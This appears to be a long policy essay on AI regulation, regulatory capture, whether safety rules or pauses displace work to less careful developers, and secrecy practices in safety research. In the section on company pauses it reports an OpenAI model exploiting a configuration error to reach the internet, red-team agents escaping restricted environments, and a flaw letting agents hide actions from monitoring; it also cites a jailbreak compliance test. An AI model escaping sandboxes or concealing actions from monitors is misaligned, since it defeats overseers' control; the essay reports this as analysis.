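On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for choosing independent organisations to verify AI systems, and Assembly Bill 1405 requires anyone who audits compliance with state AI law to register from 2029. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the second, said the public could not expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it thought California should not create its own system while national and international standards were still developing.

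OpenAI gave up little by offering its support. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law makes a developer buy an audit, but that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm. This rewards companies for being careful if auditors are strict, but if auditors are lenient, companies can buy legal protection without becoming any safer, and the richest can most easily afford it.

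To keep auditors honest, Bill 1405 bars them from reviewing their own earlier work or having a financial interest that would affect their judgement. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. But companies still choose whether to hire them, so an auditor with a reputation for being strict may lose business.

Nine days later Newsom issued an order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year, which would have disappointed OpenAI if it hoped that mild laws would settle the matter. The order also raised the possibility of placing the verification organisations inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" for AI that the government could verify.

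President Trump took a different approach on 29 September, when he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee this. The one-page accord is voluntary. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

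| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The largest AI developers | People who audit AI systems | The six companies that signed |
| Outside audits | Compulsory every year | Optional | Promised, with no legal duty |
| What auditors check | Whether the company follows its own plan | Whether the company's controls comply with state law | Whether the company's controls work as it intended |

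Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. That puts the largest companies in charge of writing the rules, without the participation of smaller competitors or the public. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

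People who oppose regulation because it favours big companies therefore have to explain why those companies would benefit less without it. Pritzker made a similar argument when he signed the Illinois law, accusing Congress and the president of being captive to interests that profit from having no rules.

The accord could still do some good, and its text allows the promises to be made law later. Whether it backfires depends on how it affects the chance of a binding law. Suppose a binding law would reduce risk by 10 units and the accord reduces it by 1. The accord then does more harm than good if it lowers the probability of the law by more than 10 percentage points. A drop from 30% to 15%, for example, loses 1.5 units of expected risk reduction in exchange for 1. In that case, advocates who asked for binding rules and got the accord could have been better off getting nothing.

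### Telling capture from agreement

A company's support for a law is poor evidence of capture, because companies also support laws that are good for everyone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a law is captured, and that a leading company would support 90% of captured laws and 60% of sound ones. Learning that the company supports the law should raise that chance only to 27%.

A change that helps the company without helping the public is much better evidence of capture. If half of captured laws contain such a change at the company's request, and only 5% of sound laws do, finding one raises the estimated probability of capture from 20% to 71%. A law's drafting history therefore matters more than its list of supporters. For Illinois, it would help to know who asked for the delay until 2028 and what reason they gave. The clearer rules for auditors look more like ordinary agreement, since both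 Anthropic and a group that wanted strict regulation had raised concerns.

Private lobbying is also informative. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobby against it, so a company may praise a bill while paying an association to fight it. Sincerity is a less useful test because, as one of the experts explained, companies don't need to pay people to change their minds when they can promote people who already agree with them.

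Defenders of regulation often reply that AI companies have fought safety bills hard, which they would be unlikely to do if the bills protected them from competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and industry money paid for the campaign against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law. This is a good reply to the claim that safety rules are a plot by the largest companies to exclude everybody else, but it doesn't address the fear that those companies will get weak rules, because a company that wants weak rules would still fight strict bills and welcome mild ones.

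The best evidence will come after the laws take effect. If auditors in Illinois never find a serious fault, the attorney general never brings a case, and the officials in charge leave for jobs at the companies, capture will be a reasonable explanation. It would be evidence against capture if auditors sometimes gave a powerful company a failing result.

### Loss of control and concentration of power

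A law that reduced the number of AI developers might be good for safety even if the remaining developers had lobbied for it. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained to 80,000 Hours in November 2025 why some people who fear losing control of AI see industry concentration as helpful. Two leading developers can reach an agreement more easily than ten, and a regulator can watch them more closely.

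Toner objects that this leaves an extremely powerful technology in the hands of very few people, which has usually gone badly. Strict rules could have this effect even if lawmakers meant well. She thinks letting everyone build whatever they like is also a serious danger, and that people who worry about one danger tend to dismiss the other.

Let *d* be the probability of losing control of AI, and *u* the probability that whoever controls it abuses that power if control holds. The total risk is:

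risk = d + (1 − d)u

Suppose *u* is 10% and a law removes some competitors, cutting *d* from 30% to 20%. The law reduces the total risk unless *u* rises above about 21%. If it instead cuts *d* from 3% to 2%, it reduces the total risk only if *u* stays below about 10.9%. Both cuts remove a third of the danger of losing control, but someone who thinks that danger is large can accept a much more concentrated industry in return, while someone who thinks it is small can accept almost no added concentration.

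Toner hopes AI will develop gradually enough for other companies to keep up, so that nobody has to make this choice. Taxes and competition law could also spread power more widely, but she notes that they would not make the systems safer. Leaving the industry alone would not necessarily spread power either, because the cost of training already favours rich companies and governments.

Holden Karnofsky sees no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level without government policy. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he argues that many developers don't believe in the danger or don't care about it, so high confidence in safety would require everyone to follow the same rules. He works at Anthropic, and his wife is its president and co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in a company that supports regulation.

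But any new power a government gains passes to whoever governs next, which is why Karnofsky, in the remarks compiled in *Quotes*, does not consider such powers neutral. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successors will decide what to do with any "kill switch" and auditors stationed inside the companies that result from his order. A successor might use the switch to stop a dangerous system, or threaten to use it against a company that had criticised them. The federal government has already used a power meant for other purposes against an AI company, when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Advocates who trust today's officials with a new power need to ask whether it would still reduce risk if held by the officials they trust least.

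## Safety rules that move frontier development to less careful actors

A strict, well-drafted rule can still increase risk if somebody less careful takes over the work it stops. A company might move its training runs to a country without the rule. Or it might obey the rule and lose customers and researchers to a rival that doesn't have to. A pause in development could also lead to a jump in progress when developers start again, because chips keep improving while they wait.

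### The case that a pause would backfire

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause in AI development would make catastrophe more likely. She distinguished the pause that advocates would choose from the one that governments would probably adopt. The ideal pause would cover every country able to build powerful AI, which she thought was very unlikely because AGI would be so valuable economically and militarily that each country would have a strong reason to refuse, or to sign and then cheat.

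Belrose expected that if only some Western countries paused, illegal laboratories would appear inside them and rent computing power abroad. Researchers who cared least about safety would join laboratories in other countries, perhaps working remotely. Governments outside the pause would put more money into AI while they had a chance to get ahead. As they caught up, the countries that had paused would come under pressure to end the pause abruptly.

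She also thought a pause would harm alignment research, because researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well. She saw the years before GPT-3 as an accidental trial of this, since researchers then had no general-purpose model to study and produced theories that she thought had aged badly. Amodei later made a similar point about the models of 2023. But this argument only counts against stopping at that level. If development stopped today, researchers would still have models that can break into other companies' computers, and those models are much more useful for studying the danger.

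In the same online debate, David Manheim replied that Belrose was attacking a plan nobody had proposed. He agreed that nobody could yet monitor or enforce an immediate pause. He wanted temporary limits as a step towards stronger international ones, so the limits would never all disappear at once. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't guarantee anything will follow it. She would oppose even a global pause, because a body strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

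Much of this disagreement is about how likely a partial rule is to grow into a wider one. If a partial rule is worth +10 when other countries join and −5 when they don't, it is worth having only if the chance that they join is above one in three.

### Weighing the work that moves against the work that stays

Suppose the work of careful developers carries a total risk of 1. A rule stops a share *q* of that work. A fraction *f* of the stopped work reappears with other developers, who create *r* times as much risk for the same amount of work. The rule also makes the remaining work safer, cutting its risk by a fraction *s*. The overall effect is:

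change in risk = −q + fqr − (1 − q)s

A hypothetical rule stops a fifth of the work, and half of that work reappears with developers who are three times as risky. If the rule makes the remaining work 20% safer, the change in total risk, as a fraction of the original, is −0.2 + 0.3 − 0.16 = −0.06. If it makes the remaining work only 5% safer, the change is −0.2 + 0.3 − 0.04 = +0.06, and the rule backfires.

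Without the last term, the rule backfires whenever *f* is greater than 1/*r*. If *r* is 3, it backfires when more than a third of the stopped work reappears. Including the last term raises this threshold to 60% in the first example and 40% in the second. People who worry about displacement often leave this term out, though the purpose of the rule is usually to make the remaining work safer.

A complete pause, by contrast, sets *q* at 1 and leaves no work that it could make safer, so whether it backfires in this model depends only on *f* and *r*. Belrose's argument is therefore much stronger against a pause than against a rule such as compulsory testing.

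Testing rules probably prevent very little AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. It supposes that a company could do similar work for $25 million, even with higher salaries. It guesses that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People working at AI companies suggested 1% instead, because tests also cause delays and add complexity.

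A rule that stops 1% of the work and makes the rest 5% safer reduces risk even if everything it stops moves to developers who are three times as risky. But the essay also raises the objection that activists start with small requests and then make larger ones. A government that began by requiring tests and later imposed long delays would also raise *q*.

### How much work moves when governments regulate

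The closest estimates of displacement come from environmental policy. Carbon leakage is a rise in one country's emissions caused by limits in another. Branger and Quirion (2014) combined the results of 25 studies that used economic models to predict leakage. On average, the models predicted that emissions elsewhere would rise by 14% of the amount the policy cut at home, or 6% if the policy also taxed the carbon in imports. These figures count emissions rather than production, so they correspond to *f* times *r*, and a policy with 14% leakage keeps 86% of its benefit.

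Studies of actual trade are less consistent. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had caused leakage in manufacturing, although permits were cheap in its early years and many factories got them free. Levinson and Taylor (2008) did find displacement in American trade with Canada and Mexico, where the industries whose pollution control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports. Hanna (2010) found that American multinationals subject to tighter air pollution rules increased their output abroad by 9%.

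Steel and cement are imperfect comparisons for AI. Moving a factory is expensive, whereas a customer can switch AI models in minutes. But training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few countries can supply, so frontier development may relocate less easily than customers switch.

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, is a closer comparison to AI. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of them to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. This suggests that a privacy rule can have a high *q*. The study doesn't measure *f*, because the apps that disappeared didn't necessarily reappear somewhere with weaker rules.

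In the spring of 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italians' use of tools to bypass such blocks quickly rose. But to keep its Italian market, OpenAI made changes the regulator wanted, and it restored the service about four weeks after the block.

Many newer laws rely on the same incentive. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that sells an AI system there, so a company that moved abroad would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that accompanies the Act and has withheld some of its models from Europe, but it was already developing them in the United States, so the Act didn't displace that work.

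However, a law that depends on access to a market does little to constrain a foreign developer with no interest in selling there, and it may not cover a powerful system that a company uses only for its own research. It is also hard to enforce against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run once the developer publishes the weights.

### Who would take over the work

If the United States slowed all its own developers, Chinese developers would be the most likely to take the lead. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Amodei estimates the gap at six to 12 months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, while the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

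Individual Chinese models can look closer to the leading US models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot published those benchmark results itself, and developers tend to publish results that favor their own models.

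With a seven-month lead over Chinese laboratories, American ones could follow some safety rules and stay ahead. If the Chinese laboratories kept up their present pace, the American ones would have to go 29% slower for two years to lose that lead. A rule that slowed them by 1% would shorten the lead by about a week over the same period, while a 17% slowdown would erase a four-month lead.

If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones might too, because they learn so much from them. *America First*, an essay written after Kimi K3 came out, draws on the researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what makes such models strong. It concludes that slowing American laboratories would plausibly slow the development of open models in the rest of the world too. In that case *f* could be negative, which is very unlikely for steel, since foreign steelworks don't depend on learning from American ones.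 But the essay acknowledges uncertainty about how confident Leech is in his numbers.

Chips also limit how much frontier development could move to China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period for AI-driven acceleration will be 2027 and 2028, when Chinese chips will still be expensive and behind the best. AI Futures Project doesn't expect China to make significant numbers of its own AI chips until the early 2030s, even if the United States keeps enforcing its sanctions poorly. Anthropic also thinks democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, though it says Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in how people see the gap.

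Estimating *r* is harder. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on their safety practices. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI got Ds, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu got Fs. These grades rank the companies but don't measure how much more dangerous a company with an F is than one with a C.

Later that year, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured something closer to a ratio. When its testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models, a ratio of about 12. The testers worked for a government that wants American AI to win, and they measured only one kind of carelessness. A less capable model can also do less damage when it complies, so *r* for catastrophic risk could be far below 12 while Chinese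 models are behind, and rise as they catch up.

The table shows how much these guesses matter. Every row assumes that the rule makes the remaining work 5% safer.

| Assumption | q | f | r | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the stopped work reappears | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 | +0.06 |
| A tenth reappears, roughly as in studies of carbon leakage | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 | −0.18 |
| A tenth reappears with much riskier developers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 12 | 0 |
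| A cheap rule, but everything it stops reappears | 0.01 | 1 | 3 | −0.03 |
| Foreign developers slow down too | 0.2 | −0.1 | 3 | −0.30 |

The answer also depends on whom the rule covers. If a single American company restrains itself, most of its customers can go to another American company, so *f* may be close to 1. But *r* is then probably much lower than for a Chinese developer, and if the two companies are equally risky, moving work from one to the other leaves total risk unchanged. It also isn't always obvious which company is the careful one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

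### Computing power built up during a pause

A pause could cause trouble even if every developer obeyed it. Belrose pointed out that most proposals would stop companies from training more capable models but let chipmakers carry on. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, *t* years of waiting multiply it by:

2^(t/2.5)

After a one-year pause, the same money would buy 32% more computing power. After ten years it would buy 16 times as much, and after 20 years 256 times as much. If developers could use all the extra computing power at once when the pause ended, AI might improve suddenly. Belrose thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, because nobody has time to notice and correct a fault before the next system arrives.

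She accepted that governments could lift a pause in stages, but doubted that they would manage it carefully. They could also restrict chip development, but she thought this would be much harder politically because gamers and scientists use the same chips. A long pause might slow chip development by itself, since AI companies would have less reason to buy chips.

Even a sudden catch-up would not necessarily bring dangerous AI sooner than if there had been no pause, because developers would otherwise have used the better chips as they appeared. But it would shorten the time between the first worrying systems and the truly dangerous ones, which is when Christiano expects the most useful safety research. Suppose a pause gives researchers an extra year with today's models, but the jump afterwards takes away three months with near-dangerous ones. The pause then helps their research overall only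 if a month with the near-dangerous models is less than four times as useful as a month with today's.

The extra year is also worth little unless something improves during it, as Landau-Taylor points out. He argues that advocates of delay have never explained why going slower would lead to more care. He also thinks the American government has become less competent over time, so a delay could hand the most important decisions to worse leaders. His evidence for this decline is mostly his impression of successive administrations, and he says little about what safety researchers would do in the meantime.

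### Anthropic's change of policy

Voluntary restraint by one company tests the displacement argument on a small scale, because every rival remains free to take its place. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy in which it promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its competitors at first copied the policy. Anthropic (2026) recalls that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have done so since. This was an easy test, because a company gives up little by copying a policy until the policy stops it from doing something.

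Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the decision as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

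The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up its promise partly because of displacement it expected but had not yet seen. It also did so because tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might find it impossible to put the strictest security measures in place alone.

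Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that would have let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent protections. They also think the promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could have forced an expensive pause.

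Under the new policy, Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot. The first situation may be rare, because the leading American companies are only a few months apart. A single careless competitor with such a model rules out the second. If every company adopted these conditions, one reckless developer in a close race could release all the others from their commitment to delay.

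Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, and its July revision of the policy still includes the appendix on competitors. Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody will keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If that happens, the fear of displacement will have lowered safety standards even though no work has moved.

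### What happened when companies paused

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to reach the live internet and to communicate with other agents they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

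This is some evidence against Landau-Taylor's claim that going slower doesn't produce more care, though going slower didn't produce complete security. In late October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several more weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but the groups had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

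There is little sign that rivals gained from the pause. By 18 November Google had released four models in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis ranked the newest third for intelligence, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Google's run of releases began at about the time OpenAI's pause ended, but companies take months to develop a model, so an 11-day pause probably had little effect on it. A loss of customers would also be weak evidence that the pause helped rivals, because ChatGPT's market share had already fallen below 50% by June as more people chose Google's Gemini (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026).

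Anthropic's delay was longer. On 30 November the company said it had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and that it might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. It was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had stopped promising to hold back nine months earlier, but the delay shows that it was willing to do so in a close race.

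Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over Chinese developers, but it could be half of a lead over another American company. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that morning. This suggests that shareholders didn't expect rivals to take much business, but the rise is hard to interpret because Amodei had also proposed new laws that day, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. In any case, share prices reflect expected profits and don't measure whether the work that moves goes to somebody more dangerous.

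Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. If this is true, the company has recovered well each time, since it still had one of the two highest-ranked models in November. A company with less money might not recover so easily.

Researchers have not clearly moved as Belrose predicted either. She expected the least cautious to leave for places without a pause. In 2026 several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic, some because they thought it was pushing the industry towards AI that improves itself. However, researchers who change jobs to escape safety rules would be harder to notice, because they have less reason to announce it.

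None of these pauses was long enough to test the fear of a build-up in computing power. At the rate Belrose used, a dollar buys less than 1% more computing power after 11 days and about 3% more after six weeks. The pauses were also too short for a rival to build a laboratory or for a government to change its plans, so we can't infer from them what would happen during the multi-year pause that some advocates want.

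Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try the idea by itself with a wait of 14 days, and the difference suggests how much it matters whether competitors have to follow the same rule.

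## Practices for limiting backfire in safety research

Companies and research groups can take some precautions without anyone's permission. A company can wait 14 days before using a new model. A research group can choose a project that helps safety more than capabilities, control who hears about the results during the work, and decide how much to publish at the end. Several groups have published their rules for such precautions, but there is much less information about how well the rules have worked.

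### Choosing the project

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer researchers a questionnaire about how their own work affects existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction. Six of its 15 questions are about the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers first explain how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. They then argue against themselves by describing a way it could hasten capabilities or the dangers of AI. The other four questions need only a yes or no:

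- Does the work advance tasks that people usually consider capabilities research?
- Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or carrying out clear instructions?
- In humans, does general intelligence or education strongly predict the skill in question?
- Does it improve safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities?

A risk of backfire counts against a safety project but doesn't rule it out. Researchers can often reduce this risk by narrowing the project. For example, someone who wants truthful models could work on honesty, meaning whether a model asserts what it believes, and leave out general accuracy, which developers are already trying to improve.

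Hendrycks and Mazeika also want researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and general capabilities. Suppose an image classifier is right 80% of the time and notices 70% of anomalies, which are inputs unlike anything in its training. A new method raises these figures to 85% and 80%. If ordinary classifiers with 85% accuracy notice 78% of anomalies, eight points of the ten-point gain would be expected from the higher accuracy alone, and only two are additional safety progress.

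The questionnaire would have flagged RLHF, but it might not have flagged the interpretability research that inspired the H3 design. That research didn't itself make any model more capable, so the researchers would have had to predict that someone would use it to build a rival to the Transformer. The questionnaire's list of general goals also includes helpfulness, informativeness and research, so almost any work on today's language models gets at least one yes. And researchers fill in the questionnaire themselves, usually about work they already want to do.

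Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study the problems that matter. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can use the ones other people build. Christiano comes close to conceding that he could have left his early work on RLHF to others.

Guest and colleagues think four problems could make alignment work counterproductive, the first being the balance between safety and capabilities. They list the problems roughly in order of expected harm, but did not try to rank them rigorously.

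| Problem | How alignment work backfires | Some of the recommended remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Relative progress | It advances capabilities more than safeguards | Have outside experts attack the case for a project; share some findings only with people working on safety |
| False sense of security | People believe a system, or AI in general, is safer than it is | Use outside auditors; state whether a method should still work on more capable systems |
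| Dangerous valley | A system becomes safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but not safe enough for society | License risky systems; protect model weights from theft |
| Bad principal | The people who control an aligned system want to misuse it | Keep malicious actors away from powerful systems and large computing clusters |

Researchers and their funders can act on the first two problems, but the others mostly require action by governments or the companies that hold the models. Guest and colleagues warn that large funding programmes with vague definitions of safety are especially likely to fund capabilities research, because applicants can describe almost anything as alignment.

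One paper suggests several projects that should reduce large risks more than they make AI useful, such as deliberately building small misaligned models to study how misalignment arises and behaves. But some of the paper's reviewers disagreed with its examples. If experts can't agree on which projects meet this standard, a funder who applies it carefully may still choose badly.

### Restricting who knows

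Researchers often discover only after starting a project that its results could speed up AI. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* of Conjecture, an AI safety company, is one of the few detailed sets of rules for this situation. It was published in July 2022. An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread, but the policy covers only information that could bring AGI closer, such as a technique for training networks faster. It forbids staff to reveal the company's interest in a technique that someone else has already published, because that interest could draw attention to the technique.

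Conjecture classifies every project as secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the people who know about it, and a private one has a list of the groups who do. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. Staff share sensitive information by word of mouth where possible. An "infohazard coordinator" knows about every project and settles disputes over who may join one. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, held this role. Conjecture dismisses anyone, including its leaders, who leaks on purpose, but not people who make honest mistakes.

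The policy justifies the lists with some arithmetic. If each person who knows a secret has a probability *k* of keeping it, the chance that all *n* of them do is:

kⁿ

If 30 people know a secret and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that they all keep it is only 21%. With five such people, the chance is 77%. Shortening the list to five therefore helps more than raising the reliability of all 30 people to 98%, which gives a 55% chance.

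Readers immediately noticed drawbacks to these rules. One predicted that consulting outsiders would stretch decisions that should take days into months. The same reader worried that Leahy, as the only person who knew everything, would have nobody to discuss the company's strategy with. Conjecture admitted that secrecy can be lonely, particularly for staff whose friends are mostly colleagues, and that lonely people are more likely to leak.

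Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter. Another reader asked for a report after six months, but noted that the policy might make such a report hard to write. The company kept publishing some interpretability research, and by 2023 it had moved to a different research programme. Outsiders cannot tell what it held back or whether any of that mattered. The policy also binds the company only as long as its leaders want it to. Leahy had earlier helped found EleutherAI, which did its research openly.

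### When the most optimistic group decides

A careful policy at one organisation may achieve nothing if others have the same result. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning groups can each release a result, and each does so if it estimates that the effect will be positive. Some estimates will be too high and some too low. The result stays unpublished only if every group decides against release, so the group with the highest estimate decides for everyone.

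If a release would be harmful, and each of *n* groups independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that somebody releases it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of mistakenly releasing the same harmful research, the probability that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This holds even if no group is reckless or selfish.

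The simplest remedy is to ask others before acting. If a release needs the agreement of any two of the ten groups, the chance of a harmful one falls to 26%, and if it needs three, to 7%. This works because the groups' errors are independent. If all ten rely on the same mistaken argument, they will all be wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release is 10% however many must agree.

A group can also correct its own judgement without a vote. Suppose it initially thinks a release is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and that every group judges correctly 90% of the time. If its own analysis favours release, it should be 90% confident that release is safe. If it learns that one other group examined the same result and decided against release, its confidence should drop to 50%. If two other groups did, it should drop to 10%. However, it is hard to know why other groups haven't published.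 They may have decided against it, or they may never have found the result.

Bostrom and his co-authors go further and suggest a principle of conformity, under which a group should sometimes defer to the others even when it remains confident that they are wrong. The danger is that a field that always defers to its majority will suppress people who are right before everyone else. The principle also requires groups to discuss a result they are trying to keep quiet, and competing companies have little reason to trust one another with it.

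In 1939 Leo Szilard asked other nuclear physicists to withhold results on whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, so the others' restraint had little effect.

Requiring too much agreement makes it hard to release safe results. At Conjecture, making a private result public required agreement from every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. If ten people each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe release, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Secret projects also needed everyone's consent to share more widely, and one reader pointed out that this made the secrecy harder to lift as more people learned the secret. Requiring two or three approvals from a larger group prevents any one person from releasing or blocking a result alone, though the approvers may still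 make the same mistake.

### Publishing in part, late or not at all

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took the most restrictive approach. In 2018 it decided to keep most of its results internal unless it had a specific reason, usually a safety benefit, to release them. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, an essay critical of this kind of secrecy, quotes someone from inside the project who later judged that "we were overly cautious with infosec". People on the project had feared that a way of thinking useful for both alignment and capabilities would spread from MIRI to other safety researchers and from them to OpenAI. The person quoted thought the project had too little evidence of this risk to justify sharing so little. One commenter on the essay believed MIRI had lost its leading place in AI safety partly because it published so little, though another noted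 that it had recently begun to publish much more.

When a finding helps both safety and capabilities, Guest and colleagues propose a middle course of sharing it only with people who work on safeguards. In 2023, the British government's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, both expressed some intention to help with such exchanges. Guest and colleagues don't recommend restricted sharing as a general rule. It goes against scientific norms of openness, and they expect it will often be inappropriate because it makes findings harder to check and build on.

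Delaying publication works much better for security flaws than for insights into how to build better models. A flaw, such as those METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI, becomes much safer to publish once somebody has repaired it, so the delay has a natural end. A delay in publishing an insight has no such end point, because there is nothing to repair.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has a different rule for insights. If people will have to discover an idea on the way to AGI, he keeps it to himself until somebody else publishes it, and only then discusses the safety research that depends on it. He considers this a clear win, because the safety work isn't needed until the idea is known. But the rule works only if whoever finds the idea next publishes it. A company may instead keep it as a trade secret, and Byrnes could still be waiting when the company uses it.

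This is a growing difficulty because companies now have commercial reasons to keep research to themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and Marks does with some of his safety work at Anthropic. Commercial secrecy may slow competitors, but it doesn't stop a company from using its own results to advance its models. It can also keep a safety method from the companies that need it most.

### What secrecy costs

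Much of the essay's case against secrecy rests on the overlap between safety and capabilities research. Anyone who works out how to build a safe general intelligence will have learned a good deal about how to build any general intelligence. A researcher who drops every idea with a possible use in capabilities research may therefore drop the ideas most likely to work. Secrecy also means that safety researchers talk to each other less, and companies building powerful systems cannot use safety methods they have never seen. As one commenter put it, a small group "carefully not talking to anyone else" cannot get its solution adopted by every leading laboratory.

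Secrecy also makes errors less likely to be caught. Suppose each person who reads a result has a 5% chance of noticing a serious error in it. Five readers together have a 23% chance of catching it, 30 have a 79% chance, and 100 are almost certain to catch it. Conjecture's calculation includes the added risk of a leak from each extra reader, but not the added chance that the reader will find an error.

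Two of Guest and colleagues' recommendations conflict. Restricting a finding may keep it from people who would use it to advance capabilities, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to discover that a safety method doesn't work, which can create a false sense of security. Confidential outside review reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it, because a few reviewers will catch fewer errors than a whole field would.

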